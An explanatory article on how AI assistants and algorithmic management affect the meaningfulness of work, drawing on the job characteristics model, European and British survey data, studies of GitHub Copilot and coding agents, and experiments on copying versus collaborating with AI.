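# How AI Changes the Meaningfulness of Work

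## What meaningful work is and how it is measured

AI can change what a job is like without changing who holds it or what it pays. Researchers who study this effect look at which tasks a person does, who decides how to do them, which skills they require, and whether the person thinks the result is worthwhile.

An imaginary grant writer at a hospital charity interviews nurses about the equipment they need, works out the argument, then drafts, revises and submits the application. After the charity buys an AI writing assistant, the assistant turns the nurses' notes into a draft within a minute, and the writer checks the figures, corrects the tone and approves the text. The writer's contract, salary and weekly hours stay the same, so employment statistics would not change. The charity may even win more money for its patients. But the writer spends the day differently, and may think better or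 worse of the job as a result.

### Meaning, enjoyment and satisfaction

Meaningful work is work that the person doing it considers worthwhile, significant or purposeful. Organisational psychologists have studied it for decades. Economists started studying it late, because their standard models treat work as something unpleasant that people do for the income. *The Economics of Meaningful Work* (Hendriks and Cnossen, 2026) found 43 relevant articles in the leading economics journals.

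Workers judge for themselves whether their work is meaningful, so meaningfulness is different from objective social usefulness. Someone who fills vaccine vials on a production line helps to save lives even if they never think about it, and someone else may take great pride in work that does little for anybody.

Meaning also differs from enjoyment, from engagement (energy and absorption while working) and from job satisfaction, which is an overall judgment of the job that accounts for pay, hours, management and the alternatives. Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, give nursing and teaching as the obvious examples of jobs where these differ. A nurse can find the shifts exhausting and the conditions poor and still be sure that the work matters. Conversely, someone in a comfortable, well-run office job may suspect that nobody would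 notice if the job disappeared. Painful moments can even be the meaningful ones. In the interviews behind MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Makes Work Meaningful*, people often cried as they described the times when their work had meant most to them.

The survey data fit this picture. Among European employees, Nikolova and Cnossen found a correlation of 0.33 between meaningful work and satisfaction with working conditions (1 would mean the two always move together). Meaning's correlations with stress, engagement and enthusiasm were between 0.1 and 0.4. These connections are real but loose, so studies of AI that measure only satisfaction provide limited evidence about meaning. A tool could make the grant writer's day easier and the writer more content, yet make the work seem less worth doing.

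Task meaning is the same judgement about a single activity within a job. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, distinguish it from the meaning of the whole job, which they treat as a broader assessment of how far work meets a person's psychological needs. The grant writer could find checking drafts tedious and still value a job that pays for scanners. The job could also lose most of its meaning if that meaning had come from the hours spent with the nurses and those hours disappeared.

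Most experiments manipulate task meaning. Researchers tell some participants that their work will help others or contribute to research, tell the rest that it will be ignored or thrown away, and compare the two groups' behavior. Most surveys instead ask about the whole job, so a result from a short experimental task needs further argument before it applies to a job someone has held for ten years. Questions about single moments can also give inconsistent results. Nikolova and Cnossen cite one analysis of American time-use diaries in which working was associated with less meaning than other activities, and one of German diaries in which work ranked among the most meaningful parts of the day.

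### The job characteristics model

*Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) gives the most widely used account of how a job's content produces meaning. In its job characteristics model, features of the job produce three psychological states in the worker: experienced meaningfulness, a feeling of responsibility for the outcome, and knowledge of how well the work is going. These states then produce motivation, satisfaction, good performance and low absence. The idea is that people motivate themselves when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about.

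The model is based on five features. The table lists them, with ratings from 1 to 7 that the grant writer might give each one before and after getting the assistant.

| Job characteristic | What the rating measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different abilities the job calls on | 5 | 4 |
| Task identity | How far the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work | 5 | 3 |
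| Task significance | How much the work matters to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | How far the worker decides what to do, when and how | 5 | 4 |
| Feedback | How clearly the work itself shows whether it is going well | 5 | 5 |

Skill variety, task identity and task significance contribute to experienced meaningfulness. Hackman and Oldham illustrate significance by comparing workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes with workers who fill boxes with paper clips. The two jobs may take equal skill, but the brake workers are much more likely to find their work meaningful. Variety can make an activity meaningful even when little is at stake, which is how they explain the appeal of puzzles and parlour games. Autonomy contributes to the feeling of responsibility, and feedback contributes to knowledge of results.

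A formula combines the five ratings into a Motivating Potential Score:

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Before the assistant arrives, the first three ratings average 5, and the score is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Afterwards they average (4 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 4, and the score is 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. If the charity had let the writer decide when to use the assistant, autonomy would have stayed at 5 and the score would have been 100.

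Scores can range from 1 to 343, and the multiplication gives autonomy and feedback more weight than the other characteristics. A job with 7s everywhere except a 1 for skill variety scores 245. If the 1 is for autonomy instead, the job scores 49. Hackman and Oldham intended this because they thought that significance could make up for a lack of variety, but that nothing could make up for a lack of autonomy or feedback.

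The score measures a job's power to motivate, and the model ties only one part of it to meaning, the average of the first three ratings, which fell from 5 to 4. The fall from 125 to 80 is therefore not a 36 percent loss of the job's meaning. The percentage also depends on the arithmetic, since adding the same ratings gives a fall from 25 to 21, or 16 percent.

Hackman and Oldham's own data gave little support for multiplying the ratings. They surveyed 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. Their multiplied score correlated at 0.46 with internal motivation and 0.49 with general satisfaction, while a plain sum of the five ratings reached 0.51 and 0.52. They called differences of this size negligible, but a more complicated formula ought to predict better than a simple sum. They also recognised that it might not, because multiplying ratings compounds the error in each one and assumes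 that a 6 stands for twice as much autonomy as a 3, which a questionnaire can't guarantee.

Most later studies also supported adding the ratings rather than multiplying them. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) lists a test on 1,193 blue-collar workers in Ontario that favoured simple addition, and another on 195 positions that found no evidence for the multiplied version. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies, which also favoured addition. The multiplied score did better in one study of 94 nursing employees, but only at detecting differences in how people respond to their jobs. Boonzaier and colleagues recommend adding the ratings.

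The model's broader claim has held up much better. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) pooled 259 studies with 219,625 participants. Motivating features like those in the model accounted for 34 percent of the differences between workers in job satisfaction, and social features, such as support from colleagues, for another 17 percent. *Beyond Motivation* (Parker, 2014) reports that the same analysis found experienced meaning to be the main link between job features and their effects, and that only autonomy was associated with better performance when performance was measured objectively. Most of the pooled studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the job features or the outcomes came first, though Parker notes that studies following workers over time also find better attitudes after employers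 enrich jobs.

The model's more detailed claims have weaker support. Boonzaier and colleagues found little support for the claim that each feature works through its own psychological state, and the 1976 data had already given some reason to doubt it. When Hackman and Oldham used all five features together to predict experienced meaningfulness, skill variety had a weight of 0.30 and task significance 0.27. Autonomy and feedback, which the model doesn't connect to meaningfulness, each had a weight of 0.17, and task identity had a weight of 0.05.

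If that pattern held generally, the grant writer's smaller loss of autonomy might do more damage than the larger loss of no longer completing a whole task. One survey from the 1970s can't show that it does, particularly because jobs that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. But the survey is a reason not to assume that people mostly value work for the chance to complete something from start to finish.

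### Psychological needs and survey questions

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which starts from the person instead of the job. It holds that people have three basic needs. Autonomy is a sense of choice over what one does. Competence is the sense that one can master difficult tasks and have an effect. Relatedness is mutual care between a person and the people around them, who at work are mainly colleagues and bosses. According to the theory, work that meets all three needs becomes meaningful, while people need pay and other outside rewards to keep doing work that meets them only in part.

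The five-feature score does not include relatedness, and that omission could matter for AI. If the grant writer starts asking the assistant questions that used to go to a colleague, the two may talk less, but none of the five ratings has to change. *Robots in the Workplace* (Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, 2020) gives a philosophical account that does cover this kind of loss. It counts social relationships among five aspects of meaningful work, alongside purpose, skills and self-development, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy, and argues that robots can strengthen or weaken all five.

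Nikolova and Cnossen tested the theory on 48,420 employees from 30 European countries, using the 2005, 2010 and 2015 waves of the European Working Conditions Survey. Relatedness mattered most. With other conditions held equal, workers who scored ten points higher on support from their boss and colleagues scored about 1.7 points higher on meaning, with both measured from 0 to 100. The same difference in autonomy was associated with about 1.3 points more meaning, and in competence with 0.4. One version of the model explained only about a fifth of the differences in meaning between workers, and the three needs accounted for about 60 percent of that fifth.

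Nikolova and Cnossen measured meaningful work by asking workers two questions: whether their job gives them the feeling of doing useful work, and whether it gives them the feeling of work well done. Psychologists often prefer a longer questionnaire, the Work and Meaning Inventory, which covers whether people find their career meaningful, whether their work helps them make sense of the world, and whether it serves some greater good. As of 2020, no nationally representative survey had included it.

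Britain's Skills and Employment Survey included questions about meaning for the first time in 2024. In *What makes work meaningful?* (2026), the Institute for the Future of Work summarizes the answers of 5,465 workers, who reported how often they felt that they had done a job well, that their work was useful and that they belonged. Nearly 80 percent consistently felt they had done a job well, and three-quarters felt their work was useful. Only 1 to 3 percent never had such feelings. Pay had almost no correlation with meaning, but 42 percent of people who could apply their skills always felt useful, compared with 16 percent of those with little chance to apply them.

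Such favourable answers make changes harder to detect. The median score in the European data was about 90 out of 100. With so many people near the top of the scale, a survey has little room to register an improvement, and it can miss a decline among people who still tick "agree" but with less conviction than before.

The choice of questions also affects the results. A sense of belonging looks more like a cause of meaningful work than a part of it, and if a measure includes belonging, supportive managers will almost automatically appear to make work meaningful. Adjusting for differences in autonomy, support and many other conditions can also change how occupations rank. Machine operatives came near the bottom of the British survey, but plant and machine operators scored above managers in Nikolova and Cnossen's data after such an adjustment.

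An older concern is that workers' moods may distort how they describe their own jobs. Someone in a bad mood may give low ratings to both the job's variety and its meaning, making the two ratings correlate because of mood alone. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Hackman and Oldham had researchers watch each job for an hour or two and rate it independently, and the typical correlation between their ratings and the workers' was 0.65.

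Adaptation is harder to deal with. People get used to poor conditions and come to expect less, so workers surveyed a year after an AI system arrives might report being content, even if they would have reported a loss in the first month. People who care a lot about meaning also tend to choose jobs they find meaningful, and some of them leave when the job changes. A single survey can't separate these effects from the effect of the technology. Surveying the same workers before and after the system arrives, along with similar workers who did not get it, separates them much better.

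### The earlier dispute over machines

Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, traces the argument over whether machines degrade work back two centuries. He quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought in 1890 that monotonous work was a serious evil only when it led to a monotonous life. Scientific management in the early twentieth century gave reason to doubt this view. Its practitioners broke jobs into simple motions and left the thinking to managers, and Parker recounts that strikes, absences and resignations followed.

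In 1951 Eric Trist and Kenneth Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, described how mechanised longwall mining changed work in British coal mines. Small groups of miners had previously handled the whole job of getting coal, at their own pace. The new method split the job into stages, one per shift, so men worked at isolated tasks and depended on strangers from the shift before. Absence and conflict rose. Later studies by Trist and colleagues found that pits with similar equipment did better when they let teams share out the whole cycle among themselves. They concluded that the same machinery can be used with several ways of arranging the work, and that employers should design the machinery and the work together.

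The American sociologist Robert Blauner was more hopeful about the machines themselves. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) he compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. Alienation, by which he meant powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and estrangement from one's own activity, was worst on the car assembly line. It was lower in automated chemical plants, where operators monitored a continuous process and could move about freely, and Blauner expected further automation to create more jobs like these. Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued the opposite in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that managers use machinery to take planning and judgement away from workers, which makes their labour cheaper and easier to control, and that the same was happening in offices as in factories.

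On average, workers' reports support Blauner. *Placing job characteristics in context*, a meta-analysis of changes since 1975, found that workers came to see their jobs as having more skill variety and autonomy. This average can easily hide trades that changed as Braverman described, and it reflects workers moving into different jobs as well as changes in existing ones.

### AI that assists and AI that manages

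Both outcomes remain possible with AI. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharon Parker and Gudela Grote's argument that digital technology in general can improve or worsen work. It can increase workers' autonomy by giving them information they need to make decisions, or reduce it by automating those decisions. It can take over routine tasks and leave workers the skilled ones, or it can standardise the skilled ones. Its feedback can help people improve or become surveillance.

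How AI affects a job depends largely on whether the software assists the worker or manages them. An AI assistant, often sold as a "copilot", drafts, suggests or carries out tasks for a worker who stays responsible for the result. It first changes the content of the job, which affects skill variety and task identity. Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's job, such as assigning work, giving instructions, or monitoring, rating, rewarding or punishing workers. It can greatly change autonomy and feedback even if every task stays the same. For example, the charity could buy a system that does no writing, but chooses which application the grant writer works on next, allows ninety minutes for it and scores the result.

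Some products both assist workers and monitor them. A call-centre tool that suggests replies can also count how often each agent accepts them and report the figure to a supervisor. Agents who know this have a reason to accept suggestions they would otherwise rewrite.

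## Which tasks AI takes and which it leaves

Most jobs mix tasks that the worker values with tasks that the worker would happily lose, so AI's effect on meaning depends partly on which ones it takes over. To calculate that effect, treat the job as a bundle of tasks. Each task takes up a share of the worker's time, s, and the worker gives it a meaning rating, m. The average meaning of the tasks is

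M = Σ s·m

where Σ means multiplying each task's share by its rating and adding up the results.

A consultant might spend 40 percent of the week drafting reports, 40 percent on administration and 20 percent with clients, and rate the meaningfulness of these tasks 7, 3 and 8 out of 10. The average, weighted by time, is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. The table shows this starting point and three possible outcomes after the firm introduces AI. The consultant's ratings of these tasks stay the same in each case, and the new task of checking is rated 4.

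| Task | Rating | Before AI | AI halves administration | AI does most of the drafting | AI drafts, and clients get the saved time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 7 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Checking | 4 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Administration | 3 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Client contact | 8 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Average meaning, M | | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

If AI halves the administration and the consultant spends the saved time on reports and clients, M rises from 5.6 to 6.5. If AI does most of the drafting and the consultant checks its drafts instead, M falls to 4.7. In the last column, AI takes over just as much drafting, but checking is quick and the consultant spends the remaining time with clients, so M is 5.5. Losing a well-liked task can therefore do little damage if the worker gets the time back for something as good. Saving time on a dull task leaves M at 5.6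 if a manager fills that time with colleagues' paperwork.

Ratings can change as well as shares. If s′ and m′ are the values after AI arrives, the total change splits exactly into two parts:

M′ − M = Σ(s′ − s)m + Σ s′(m′ − m)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of changes in how the tasks feel. Every change in the table belongs to the first sum. Suppose instead that AI halves the administration and also supplies some of the phrasing in the reports, so the consultant rates drafting 6 instead of 7. Drafting fills half the week, so the second sum is 0.5 × (6 − 7) = −0.5, and M is 6.0 instead of 6.5.

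The split depends on how one lists the tasks. If one counts checking as part of drafting, drafting still takes 40 percent of the week in the bad case, but its average rating drops to 4.75. The total loss is still 0.9, but all of it now falls in the second sum. A more serious limitation is that M averages the meaning of individual tasks, which is not the same as the meaning of the whole job.

For work in general, the evidence doesn't clearly support either the first case (a rise to 6.5) or the second (a fall to 4.7). None of the studies below measured both time and meaning before and after AI. Workers say they would like the first case. Software developers, whose use of AI is the best documented, at first moved towards the coding they tend to prefer. With newer tools they seem to be writing less of the code themselves, which looks more like the second case.

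### How exposed tasks feel to workers

AI exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do a task or speed it up. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how workers feel about the highly exposed tasks they do. They recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate 171 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Each worker rated only tasks they knew well, on 33 questions about value, pointlessness, status, human skills and wellbeing. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks in the same way.

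The researchers classed tasks as exposed if they scored in the top quarter of an index that matches AI patents to task descriptions. They compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, adjusting for general differences between sectors and occupations. They counted a difference only if it was statistically reliable and at least 0.1 points, which is small on a five-point scale.

Seven of the 33 questions passed. Exposed tasks scored higher on three of them: creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the task. Less exposed tasks scored higher on the other four: awareness of other people's emotions, in-person interaction, building relationships and social connection. For example, working out a basic layout is an exposed task for an art director, while counselling a student whose personal and academic problems are connected is much less exposed.

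Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, but their data support a weaker claim. Their survey included questions about whether each task would feel meaningful or worthwhile and whether it felt pointless, but neither question is among the seven. The study therefore gives little reason to think that exposed tasks have higher values of m. Exposed tasks offer more freedom and less human contact, and in the European survey data, support from bosses and colleagues was more strongly linked to meaning than autonomy was. A worker who handed over the exposed tasks might enjoy the job less without finding it less meaningful.

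The patent index is a weak point because a company may patent a system that never works well enough to sell. Patents also cover kinds of AI, such as image analysis and route planning, that affect different tasks than chatbots do. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), criticizes exposure measures more broadly for assessing whether automating a task is feasible while ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether anyone does it.

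The language model's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. Adding the model as an extra rater also raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. But agreement still rose by 0.079, nearly three-quarters of the 0.108 gained from the real ratings, when the researchers shuffled the model's ratings between tasks. The shuffled ratings carried no useful information about any particular task. Some of the model's ratings were also too favorable. It gave the drafting of wills and contracts the lowest possible score for pointlessness, while the human raters put it near the middle of the scale.

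When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the workers' own ratings, every difference except the one in creativity remained, six of the seven in all. The creativity result changed possibly because the index and the model both start from the same written task descriptions. A word like "design" might match many AI patents and also lead a language model to rate the task as creative, regardless of how designers rate it. The findings on happiness and freedom are better supported, although the selection of the 171 tasks favoured high exposure, which limits the comparison with unexposed work.

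### Which tasks workers want to hand over

The same 202 workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them if it could do the task completely. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) compared these 620 ratings with a five-question score for how pointless the task felt. The questions covered, for example, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing the task and whether it existed only for bureaucracy or appearances. For each standard deviation increase in felt pointlessness, the wish to hand over the task rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that AI would need less human help with tasks that felt more pointless.

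Processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents scored high for pointlessness, while planning fundraising events scored low. Ratings also varied considerably within a single job. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less so. As Ghia and colleagues note, a task that feels pointless may still be useful.

Their statistical model also held the task constant, so the 0.39 link comes mainly from people who do the same task but feel differently about it. Two nurses may want different things from the same software, so an employer can't simply look up which tasks to automate. Part of the link may also come from workers who are fed up with their jobs in general, call much of the work pointless and would gladly hand it to AI.

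Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations the same question about 844 computer tasks. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which stood for wanting AI to do the task "moderately". Only 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When people favoured automation, the most common reason was to free up time for high-value work, chosen in 69 percent of cases, followed by repetitiveness in 47 percent and stress in 26 percent. These workers hoped for something like the consultant's rise to 6.5.

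Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for a small part of the differences between tasks. Even that may be an overestimate, because the survey had people think about enjoyment and job security just before they answered. Reluctance was much clearer in the arts, design and media sector, where workers favoured automating only 17.1 percent of their tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but not to do "content creation".

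These surveys are compatible with the finding that exposed tasks offer more happiness and freedom, because what AI could do (exposure) differs from what workers would give up (wishes) and from what employers buy and people use (deployment). For example, report drafting and form filling might both be exposed, and the consultant would hand over the forms. The firm might still buy a drafting tool because it bills clients for reports, and M would then fall to 4.7 although nobody's wishes had changed. Exposed tasks also differ only a little from the rest on average, so many of them could still be ones that people find dull.

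Workers' wishes seem to have little influence on which AI tools get built. Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts judge how well current AI could do each task, and their judgements had a correlation of just 0.17 with how much workers wanted to hand the task over. They also matched tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and found about the same number of companies per task whether or not workers wanted to hand it over.

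AI use did not closely follow workers' wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. That figure is less striking than it looks because it depends on how many people work in those occupations and describes early users of one product.

### Copilot and open-source developers

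How people use AI is harder to study than what they want from it, because it requires records of what they did before and after they got the tool. Open-source software projects have such records, since their code is public and most use GitHub, a website that logs every change, request and comment. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used these logs to follow developers for two years after the June 2022 launch of GitHub Copilot, which then suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed.

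GitHub made Copilot free for maintainers of highly ranked projects, while most other developers had to pay 10 dollars a month after a trial. The ranking formula was secret, so developers could not easily manipulate it, and those just inside and just outside the cutoff should have been much alike. Hoffmann and colleagues compared these two groups. Among those with free access, coding's share of all activity rose by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 44 percent. The share spent on project management, which includes answering problem reports, reviewing other people's changes and planning, fell by 10 points from about 40 percent.

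The study's explanation starts from a developer who divides limited capacity between coding and project management. Copilot makes coding take less effort, so the developer does more of it. Whether project management then shrinks depends on how easily coding can replace it. If new code brings in more questions from users, management may grow. If the developer can solve a problem with Copilot instead of discussing it with someone, management shrinks, as it did in the data.

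AI that helps with a task can therefore increase the time people spend on it. The consultant spent less time drafting because AI produced whole drafts. But the developer kept writing the program while Copilot completed lines, and spent more time coding.

This seems good for M, since earlier surveys had found that open-source maintainers felt overburdened with management and preferred to write code. But project management also includes helping users and discussing where a project should go, and developers with free access worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, from a baseline of 22. Some of them may have lost contacts that made the work worthwhile. They also explored about 15 more new projects and tried more programming languages, which probably added skill variety. The logs contain no ratings of meaning, so we can't tell from them how these changes balance out.

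The size of the effect is hard to believe. By the paper's figures, about 10 percent of developers just outside the cutoff ever used Copilot, compared with about 16 percent just inside it. Even if everyone in that 16 percent had cut project management from the average share of 40 percent to zero, the group's average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points. Hoffmann and colleagues report a fall of 10 points. Either the people who used Copilot had been doing far more management than everyone else, or the cutoff separated developers who also differed in some other way. The direction of the change is more credible because it also appeared when the researchers used other methods, such as comparing matched developers.

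The shares also count logged actions instead of hours, even though uploading code takes seconds and reviewing a colleague's proposal can take an afternoon. The logs cover only public projects, and about 46 percent of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

Open-source maintainers can also rearrange their work more freely than most employees. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar effects among developers who used a company email address, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that traditional companies often don't reorganise much even when individuals become more productive. In a large Microsoft trial, AI saved office workers time but didn't detectably change their mix of tasks.

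### Coding agents in 2026

Early research on Copilot found that code completion moved developers from joint work to solo work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that this result doesn't carry over to tools that produce the whole piece of work. When AI writes the entire program, people move from producing it to specifying, planning and evaluating.

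Coding agents are tools of this second kind. A developer describes what the software should do, and the agent writes the code and uses other programs to carry out the task. Use of these agents has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites surveys in which 31 percent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of more than 120,000 code repositories had adopted agents by February 2026.

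The most extreme change appears in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), which is based on interviews with people who both build and use software-engineering agents. One of them, with over 16 years in the industry, had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that writing code took no effort but reviewing it took a lot. This is very close to the consultant's fall to 4.7, but people who build agents for a living probably rely on them more than most.

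*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found a milder shift. In two surveys, it asked developers who use these assistants how AI had changed the time they spent on six activities, on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much more time. Writing code fell furthest below 3. Reviewing was the only activity above 3, and only slightly, with averages of 3.03 and 3.15. Of the 88 developers whose answers the study tracked, only 8 percent moved towards both less writing and more reviewing between the surveys. Developers seem to spend less time writing code, but most are not simply replacing writing with review.

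The loss of human contact is also less clear with newer tools. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that open-source projects gained modestly more contributors after adopting AI. Comments per issue or proposed change rose from 1.4 to 2.0, though the rise could be chance. These before-and-after comparisons can't separate AI's effect from other changes as well as GitHub's cutoff could, but they show no sign that developers withdrew from one another.

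Agents also bring in work that people weren't doing before. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, used agents largely outside their usual tasks, to work on unfamiliar code and technologies, do jobs they would otherwise have put off, and explore. Asked what the week's work with agents had produced, 59 percent named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". In the formula, such tasks go from a share of zero to a positive one, and they raise M if the engineer rates them above whatever they replace, as an engineer who likes learning might well do. But 18 percent of respondents mentioned the burden of verifying the agents' output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved.

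When AI does the drafting or the coding, the fall in M depends heavily on how highly people rate checking. The consultant's rating of 4 was only an assumption. With a rating of 7, the same change in tasks would have left M at 5.6.

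## From producing work to checking it

Checking a draft may take as much knowledge as writing one, and the finished document may help the same people either way. Checking can still feel like lesser work, because the draft already contains most of the decisions that shape the result.

### How an author becomes a reviewer

When the grant writer at the hospital charity writes an application without AI, the writer starts by choosing an argument. The nurses' notes might support a case about patient safety, waiting times, or staff who quit because the equipment keeps failing. The writer then puts the evidence in order, writes a draft, notices that the third paragraph doesn't follow from the second, and fixes it. By the end, the writer has made hundreds of small decisions and could defend most of them.

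The AI assistant has already chosen the draft's main argument, for example patient safety, and the writer checks the draft for problems. The writer could still switch the argument to waiting times, but that would mean discarding a finished text that reads well, two days before the deadline. Correcting a figure is much easier, so the writer makes small corrections and signs the text.

Task identity falls because the writer joins the work partway through. Autonomy also falls, though less visibly, because the writer can reject anything but in practice chooses among small corrections. Software can narrow the choice further. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes a drone-monitoring experiment in which people had six ways to deal with a drone in trouble. In most versions, the system greyed out actions that the AI did not recommend. If such a system left only one action available, the person would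 still press the button but would have no decision to make.

Task significance barely changes, since the hospital gets its scanners whether the writer produces the draft or checks it. The writer also remains accountable, because the funder will complain to them if the draft contains an invented statistic. But in Hackman and Oldham's model, people with less autonomy feel less responsible. If that is right, a writer who only reviews a draft may have to answer for it without feeling that its success or failure is their doing.

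Psychological ownership is the feeling that work is one's own. *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical paper, draws on research that traces this feeling to putting something of oneself into the work, controlling it, and knowing it closely. The writer who signs the assistant's draft has put in twenty minutes, controlled only the corrections, and might struggle to explain why the budget comes before the evidence. The paper also describes a "ghostwriter effect". In experiments, people who produced text with AI felt less ownership of it even when they formally claimed to be its author, and the feeling returned only as they contributed more themselves.

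If this account is right, how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. In passive use, the AI produces the work and the person accepts it with little change. In collaborative use, the person brings their own ideas and uses the AI to develop, question or phrase them. If the grant writer asked the assistant for objections to the waiting-times argument and then rewrote the weak paragraphs, they would still be the author in most of the ways that matter here.

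### Copying and collaborating

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of use. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, they told one group to write without AI, another to work with AI on their own ideas, and a third to copy and paste what the AI produced. Everyone then did a second task without AI. After each task, participants answered questions about ownership, meaning, enjoyment, satisfaction with the result, and self-efficacy, here meaning confidence that they could do the task without AI.

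After the first task, people who had copied reported nearly 20 percent less ownership than those who had written without AI, and nearly 10 percent less meaning and self-efficacy. People who had collaborated with the AI answered much like those who had written without it. With roughly 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss from collaborating, but it was less likely to miss one as large as the loss from copying.

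If the consultant rated checking at 6.3 instead of 4, only 10 percent below drafting, the average meaning of the week would fall to about 5.4 instead of 4.7. This calculation is rough because participants in the experiment copied text and did not have to check it. Careful checking might feel better than copying because the person contributes something, or worse because it takes effort and leaves little to show for it.

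After the first task, however, people who had copied scored up to 29 percent higher on enjoyment and satisfaction than the manual writers. A manager who surveyed staff then and asked only about these two things would conclude that the tool had improved the job, even though the same people felt that the work was less meaningful and less their own.

The advantage disappeared once everyone wrote without AI. People who had copied from the AI were 21 percent less satisfied with their results than people who had written both texts themselves, and their enjoyment had fallen sharply. Their sense of meaning and self-efficacy also stayed lower. People who had collaborated with the AI mostly avoided the drop in satisfaction.

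Yin argues that copying is pleasant because it takes little effort, which makes people reluctant to return to manual work, and that watching AI do the task well makes them feel unnecessary. The drop in satisfaction may have a simpler cause. Someone who has just submitted a polished AI text will probably find their own next text clumsy by comparison, even if it is as good as their usual writing. That would explain their lower satisfaction with the result better than it explains the lasting loss of meaning. The experiment also can't separate the effect of doing less work from the effect of seeing a machine do it. Other experiments isolate the second effect by changing only whether people think an AI or a human did the work.

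Yin concludes from the second task that returning to manual work does not easily undo the loss of meaning. But the session lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so the study shows only that the loss persisted for one more task. It could have faded within hours, or it could build up in a job where the same thing happens every day.

Timing makes satisfaction scores even harder to interpret in a real workplace. If the grant writer uses the assistant for every application, they never return to manual work, and their satisfaction might stay high for years while their sense of meaning stays low. If they use it for only some applications, their satisfaction might rise and fall from week to week, and a yearly survey would reflect only how they felt most recently.

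In an earlier study with a similar finding, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in Scientific Reports that working with generative AI improved people's performance but undermined their intrinsic motivation, meaning their wish to do a task for its own sake. According to Fortune (2025), they advised employers to combine the contributions of people and AI instead of dropping the tools. For example, a manager writing a performance review might have AI draft an outline and then adapt it to the employee.

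Evidence from larger groups fits the distinction between passive and collaborative use but is less clear about causes. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 people and found that using AI reduced both meaning and ownership. It did not report separate results for people who copied and people who collaborated, so its average may combine large losses for some people with none for others. The losses were smaller among people who were satisfied with their jobs. They may have other reasons to value their work, such as colleagues or a cause they believe in, which a single AI-written text may barely affect.

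A survey of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States suggests that passive use is common. According to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026), six in ten admitted that AI "did most of the thinking". Those who challenged the AI's answers or added their own research felt more confident and felt more strongly that the result was their own. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who already care about a piece of work are more likely to question a draft. Still, if six in ten workers let AI do most of the thinking, the good results for collaboration in Lee and Yin's experiment show what AI could do for most people more than what it does now.

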